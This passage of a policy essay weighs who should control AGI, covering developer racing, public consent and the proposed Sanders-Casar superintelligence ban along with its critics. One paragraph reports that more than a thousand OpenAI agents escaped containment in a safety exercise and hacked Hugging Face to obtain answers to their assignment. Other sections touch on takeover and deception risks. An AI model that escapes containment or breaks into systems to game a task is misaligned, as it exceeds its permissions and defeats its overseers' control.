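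This protection is weaker in practice because developers are not independent of one another. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, use similar methods and, if they are American, answer to the same president. A government that could pressure one of them could probably pressure all five.

The objection also applies to some successors more than others. It counts heavily against MAGIC, which would have the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, but much less against the supervision in Plan A, under which companies would keep competing below a limit on their models' ability.

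### Whether competition ends with one winner

Competition may also make each developer more careless. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can hostility between them. Letting teams find out how capable their rivals are can also increase it, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to take a risk.

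If racing doubled each developer's accident risk in the earlier example to 4%, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the five would be about 18%. The model cannot measure how large this effect is in practice, but Anthropic did cite its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause. However, it later delayed an AI model by at least six weeks while its rivals were close, so competition evidently leaves some room for caution.

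Bostrom thinks the choice between one developer and several depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it is like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it could produce a misaligned superintelligence, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical point while its researchers test further safeguards, and it can do that only if no competitor is close behind.

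Rivalry might not last in any case. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and the capability of AI systems, on some scale, doubles every six months. The leader's system is then twice as capable as its nearest rival's. If AI begins to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's system 2⁶ = 64 times as capable, and the rival can no longer check the leader.

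There is some evidence of such an acceleration, though not on that scale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had measured between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that there will be plenty of time. But followers can copy published methods and hire the leader's staff, which shortens the lead.

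Keeping several developers competing would probably require a public authority to block mergers, prevent one company from buying most of the chips and perhaps make the leader share access to its systems. That authority would need power over every developer, so people who want dispersed control would still need a strong regulator. They can refuse to let the regulator own or run the AGI, which would reduce the danger if someone captured the regulator.

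Competition also doesn't give any of the companies a democratic mandate. Five competing companies could together put millions of people out of work, even if none of them intended to or could have done so alone. Premise 1 would then be true of the industry but not of any single company. Voters could correct the result through their legislature, unless the companies had together become too powerful to regulate.

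### Building AGI without asking

Lovely, Torres, and Lazar and Pascal all object that companies are pursuing AGI without the public's approval. On this view, a later handover to a good successor would not supply that approval retrospectively, just as a developer who builds a tower without planning permission does not make it lawful by promising to let the council choose the manager. Critics can therefore object that calling company control temporary makes an unauthorised project sound like a public service. The label may also do harm, because people who expect a handover may see less need to stop the project while they still can.

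Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, it would kill everyone no matter who built it, so choosing its controller would be pointless. In Chan's story, Onus has a guarantee against this. Anyone who doubts that a company will have such a guarantee has a reason to oppose building AGI, regardless of who would control it.

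In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until scientists had proved it safe, or should never exist. A campaign group paid for the poll, but its respondents were asked about building the technology, which is not the case in most polls on AI regulation.

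Consent is harder to apply here than these critics suggest. Someone with an incurable disease might want AGI as soon as possible, and she did not consent to go without it. Whatever a country decides, the losing side will have to live with the result. The need for consent therefore supports a public decision but does not settle what it should be. It also counts against letting companies choose by default, especially since a country can permit AGI later more easily than it can undo AGI once it has been built.

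### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that Congress make this decision. In March 2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, had already called for a pause to ensure "the safety of humanity". Sanders argued in the office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released on 3 September, that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future of humanity, not a handful of companies. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

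Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe its main terms:

- Nobody may build or deploy superintelligence, which means a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
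- Nobody may deploy a system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.
- Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations stops at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
- After the pause, companies need a federal charter, must submit their plans before development and must get approval before releasing a system to the public.
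- The department works with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would probably ban AGI too, although its title mentions only superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which describes AGI almost exactly. The later text, as Stan reports it, covers only systems that outperform people. An AGI that only equalled people might escape that definition, but it could do AI research, and the first precursor trait, as quoted in Reason, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" such research.

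The pause would also affect far more systems than some other proposals would. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁷ at which Forethought's treaty would require permission.

The bill would give a federal department the power to decide in advance what companies may build, but it would not transfer any AGI. Congress could repeal even the permanent ban by an ordinary vote, so Americans could later withdraw the authority they had given. Other countries would have no vote, though a ban would reduce the risk to their people from American companies.

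### Who opposes the bill

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress but had support from employees of leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. By early December the bill had not become law, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Reason reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI) and thinks some Republicans might support it.

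Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, even if it had done no harm. The bill covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one such trait. The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. If they are right, the companies' current products would be illegal under the bill. The criminal penalties apply to recklessness as well as intent.

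This is a good objection to the wording. The sponsors may expect existing models to survive in a weaker form, since their summary has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But engineers would struggle to remove a model's ability to do AI research without making it worse at ordinary programming. Casar's narrower bill would face the same difficulty, because nearly every useful coding model speeds up AI research to some degree.

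The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) is a more sympathetic opponent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the first announcement, he says the country needs an AI agency and may need a pause, perhaps for years. He rejects a permanent ban that only the United States would observe. He would let companies build more capable and autonomous systems once they could show an independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient control of those systems. That would give companies a reason to work on safety, whereas a permanent ban would offer no reward for success.

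His version addresses the objection about risk better than the objection about consent. An independent authority could judge whether a system was safe, but whether the public wants a machine that could do everyone's job is not a technical question. Congress could address this by requiring its own vote before the authority approved the first AGI.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that his group wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump opposes slowing down. He told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

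### Whether others would build it anyway

Companies often answer the objection about consent by saying that if they stopped, someone worse would build AGI. This is relevant to whether stopping would make people safer, but it doesn't show that the public has agreed to anything. Even on safety, a short calculation shows how much one has to assume to make the argument.

Suppose AGI built by Onus has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and AGI built by its most likely rival has a 15% chance. If Onus stops, the rival builds AGI with probability *r*, so the risk becomes 0.15 × *r*. Stopping is safer whenever:

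- 0.15 × *r* < 0.10
- *r* < 0.67

Onus would therefore need to be more than two-thirds sure that the rival would go ahead. If the rival were only slightly more dangerous, at 11%, Onus would need to be 91% sure. If the rival were no more dangerous than Onus, stopping could never increase the risk. The calculation leaves out the benefits of AGI, which favour building it. It also leaves out the value of a delay and the chance that Onus's progress encourages the rival, both of which favour stopping.

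The excuse that "others would build it" is much more plausible for a single company than for a country. A company that stops alone leaves its competitors free to continue, but a federal law would stop all American developers together. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Amodei have indicated they would slow down if others did, which is some evidence that the excuse partly describes companies waiting for each other.

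That leaves foreign developers, mainly Chinese ones. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Marcus calls the permanent ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He is probably right if the ban lasts for decades and China never agrees to one. His objection is weaker against a pause of a year or two. Trump said in the same week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and the larger that lead is, the longer the country can stop and negotiate without falling behind.

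The success of a longer ban would depend on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AGI treaty without inspections would invite the same behaviour. Large AI projects are easier to find than biological laboratories because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But that advantage will shrink if better methods let people build AGI with fewer chips, so an early agreement would be easier to enforce than a late one.
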